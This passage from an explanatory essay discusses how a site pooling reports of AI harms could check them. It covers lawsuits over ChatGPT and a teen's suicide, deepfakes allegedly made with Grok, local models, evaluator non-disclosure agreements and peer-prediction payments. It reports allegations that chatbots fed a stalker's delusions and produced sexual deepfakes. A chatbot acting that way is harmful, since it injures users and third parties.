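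OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion from the same chat history. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

The two sides also disagreed about context. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the original complaint quoted only selected parts of the chats, and that the company had given the transcripts to the court under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. A site that pools reports should expect both sides to quote selectively, and should insist on seeing the whole conversation before it publishes a judgment.

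Even the whole conversation can't establish whether the chatbot caused his death, because nobody can rerun those months with a different chatbot or with none. Dangerous messages don't prove that he would have lived without them. A hundred recommendations to seek help also don't make the other messages harmless, just as a hotel's many good reviews don't cancel out an assault there.

Courts have to decide such questions anyway, with the help of witnesses and experts. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) brought the Raine case together with other lawsuits over ChatGPT. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the total at twelve. The families' cases were still under way in December 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, Charbel Habib, whose son Mathias died at 15, says that the words "eudaimonia"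 and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. Someone could check that count in the log, but the log wouldn't show how the words affected Mathias.

A reporting site can't establish the cause of a single death any better than a court can. It could publish the case with the cause marked as disputed, and separately test how the model responds to simulated users in distress over long conversations. Those tests could reveal a dangerous flaw years before a court decides who was responsible for a death.

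### Victims who never used the system

A group of women is suing Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that its chatbot Grok made fake sexual images (deepfakes) of them. A federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

A deepfake victim may have no account, transcript or session ID, because someone else typed the request. If a site accepted reports only from people who could prove they had used the system, it would turn her away. The site should instead ask whether anyone used the system to harm her, and let her report without answering questions about prompts and settings.

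A woman depicted in an AI-generated image can show an investigator that the image exists and that it depicts her. Proving which tool made it is harder unless the tool posted the image publicly or left a reliable mark in the file. The developer could search its records for the image, though cropping or editing might prevent a match. She may not know which tool it was, so several developers might have to search, and she would have to send them an image that she wants nobody to see. A site could reduce this further harm by sending developers a digital fingerprint, which is a code calculated from the image's contents, instead of the image itself.

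A chatbot conversation can harm someone who took no part in it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman who says the chatbot fed her stalker's delusions. She alleges that OpenAI knew he was dangerous but failed to warn the people named in his chats. Before a lawsuit, she would have had no right to read those chats, and he had little reason to show them to her. A review site could ask OpenAI to check them, but the answer would reveal something about his private conversations, so the company might reasonably refuse without a court order.

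### A model on a private computer

Some developers let anyone download their models and run them on their own computers. The developer then has no log of the conversations, and a user can change the model, its instructions or the saved transcript, then delete the evidence of the change. If a user reports that the model told them to stop taking their medication, other people may be unable to confirm that the conversation happened.

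However, anyone can download the same model files, and the model can still be tested after it is retired, as long as someone keeps a copy. An investigator can compare digital fingerprints to check whether the user's version matches the original, then run the user's question thousands of times. With the user's seed and settings, they may be able to reproduce the answer almost exactly. So although a local model can leave less evidence about a particular harm than ChatGPT does, it can provide much better evidence about a flaw in the model.

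That evidence can still mislead people about how common the flaw is. A forger could try 3,000 seeds, pick the worst answer and report it as typical. An investigator who used the same seed would get the same bad answer and might think the report had passed a demanding test. The investigator should also try several thousand new seeds, which would show the answer was rare.

### A test result that nobody may publish

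An outside evaluator may find a serious flaw but have signed an agreement not to disclose the details. The public then hears only that the evaluator found a problem, or hears nothing. Developers control much of the access that evaluators need, so an evaluator who refuses to sign may be unable to run the test.

Another evaluator bound by the same agreement could repeat the test. The first evaluator could also publish a digital fingerprint of its report on the day it finished. When the agreement expired, readers could recalculate the fingerprint and see that nobody had softened the report since. This would make it risky for a developer to ask for changes afterwards, though it wouldn't prove that the findings were right.

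Selective publication is harder to guard against. Suppose five evaluators test a model with a dangerous flaw, and each independently has a 50% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one misses it is 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). A developer that decided which results to release could almost always publish a reassuring report. A pooled site could counter this by listing every evaluation when testing begins, naming the evaluator and what is being tested. If only one of the five results were published, readers would at least know that four were missing.

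### Paying people to predict one another

When nobody can check individual reports, a site could still try to make honesty the most profitable choice. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes a method called peer prediction, in which the site pays each reporter according to how well their report predicts another user's report.

Paying people for reports that match would reward some of them for lying. If most users have good experiences, someone with a bad one will still expect the next user to have a good one, and would earn more by reporting a good one too. Peer prediction corrects for this by accounting for how surprising each report is.

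In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product gives 85% of its users a good experience, and a bad one gives 45%. Before anyone reports, the chance that a given user has a good experience is therefore 65%. If one user has a good experience, the product is more likely to be good, and the chance that another user will also have a good experience rises to 71%. If the first user has a bad experience, that chance falls to 54%.

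The site calculates these chances from Anna's report and pays her according to the probability it gave to what Ben then reports. One suitable formula, in dollars, is

payment = 1.24 + ln(probability given to Ben's report).

The 1.24 only keeps the payments from falling below zero. Suppose Anna had a bad experience and Ben will report honestly.

| Anna reports | Payment if Ben reports "good" (54%) | Payment if Ben reports "bad" (46%) | Anna's average payment |
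|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad", honestly | $0.62 | $0.46 | $0.55 |
| "Good", dishonestly | $0.90 | $0.00 | $0.49 |

Although Ben will probably report a good experience, Anna earns six cents more on average by telling the truth. A dishonest report makes the site overestimate the chance that Ben's experience is good, and she loses a lot if it is bad. Anna doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the site's calculations and believe that Ben will be honest.

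Six cents won't deter anyone with a reason to lie. If a rival offers someone $5 for a false report, the site would have to make its payments roughly 80 times as large to outbid that offer. The average honest report of a bad experience would then cost the site about $44. Payments that large would also attract people who hadn't used the product.

Collusion is a more basic weakness. If everyone agrees to report "good" regardless of what happened, each person earns $0.90, compared with an average of $0.61 when everyone is honest. If everyone agrees to report "bad", each earns $0.46, which is 15 cents less than the honest average, but a company attacking a rival could easily pay them the difference.

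Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each person's partner at random after the reports are in, so that colluders can't count on being matched with each other. The site could also look for suspicious patterns and send an expert to examine the product. Random matching helps if colluders are a small minority, but not if a forger with free accounts has filed most of the reports. Sending an expert works only if there is something to examine, and peer prediction is meant for cases where there may be nothing to examine.

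*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that a small change to the payments for reports can make honesty pay more than any other stable pattern of reporting. People then can't profit by colluding within the scheme, but a competitor could still pay them to lie.

The original method also assumes that a product's quality stays the same. Miller and colleagues warn that if a seller changed quality strategically, one customer's experience might no longer help predict the next customer's. If a developer updates a chatbot between Anna's conversation and Ben's, his experience may be poor evidence of hers, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone.

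The connection is also weaker when harms are rare. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be a safer version that seriously harms one user in 10,000 or a worse version that harms one in 1,000. Even after Anna reports that it harmed her, the chance that it will harm Ben is less than one in 1,000. Under the same payment formula, she would earn only about a hundredth of a cent more on average by reporting the harm than by saying nothing had happened.

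Peer prediction does not encourage honest reports of a harm that happens only once, because it needs one person's experience to contain information about another's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that without this link, giving the same answer every time pays at least as well as honesty. If a former partner uses an AI tool to make a sexual image of one woman, other users' experiences of the tool don't show whether her report is true. Paying her according to their reports would give her no reason to tell the truth, and she might be paid less for doing so.
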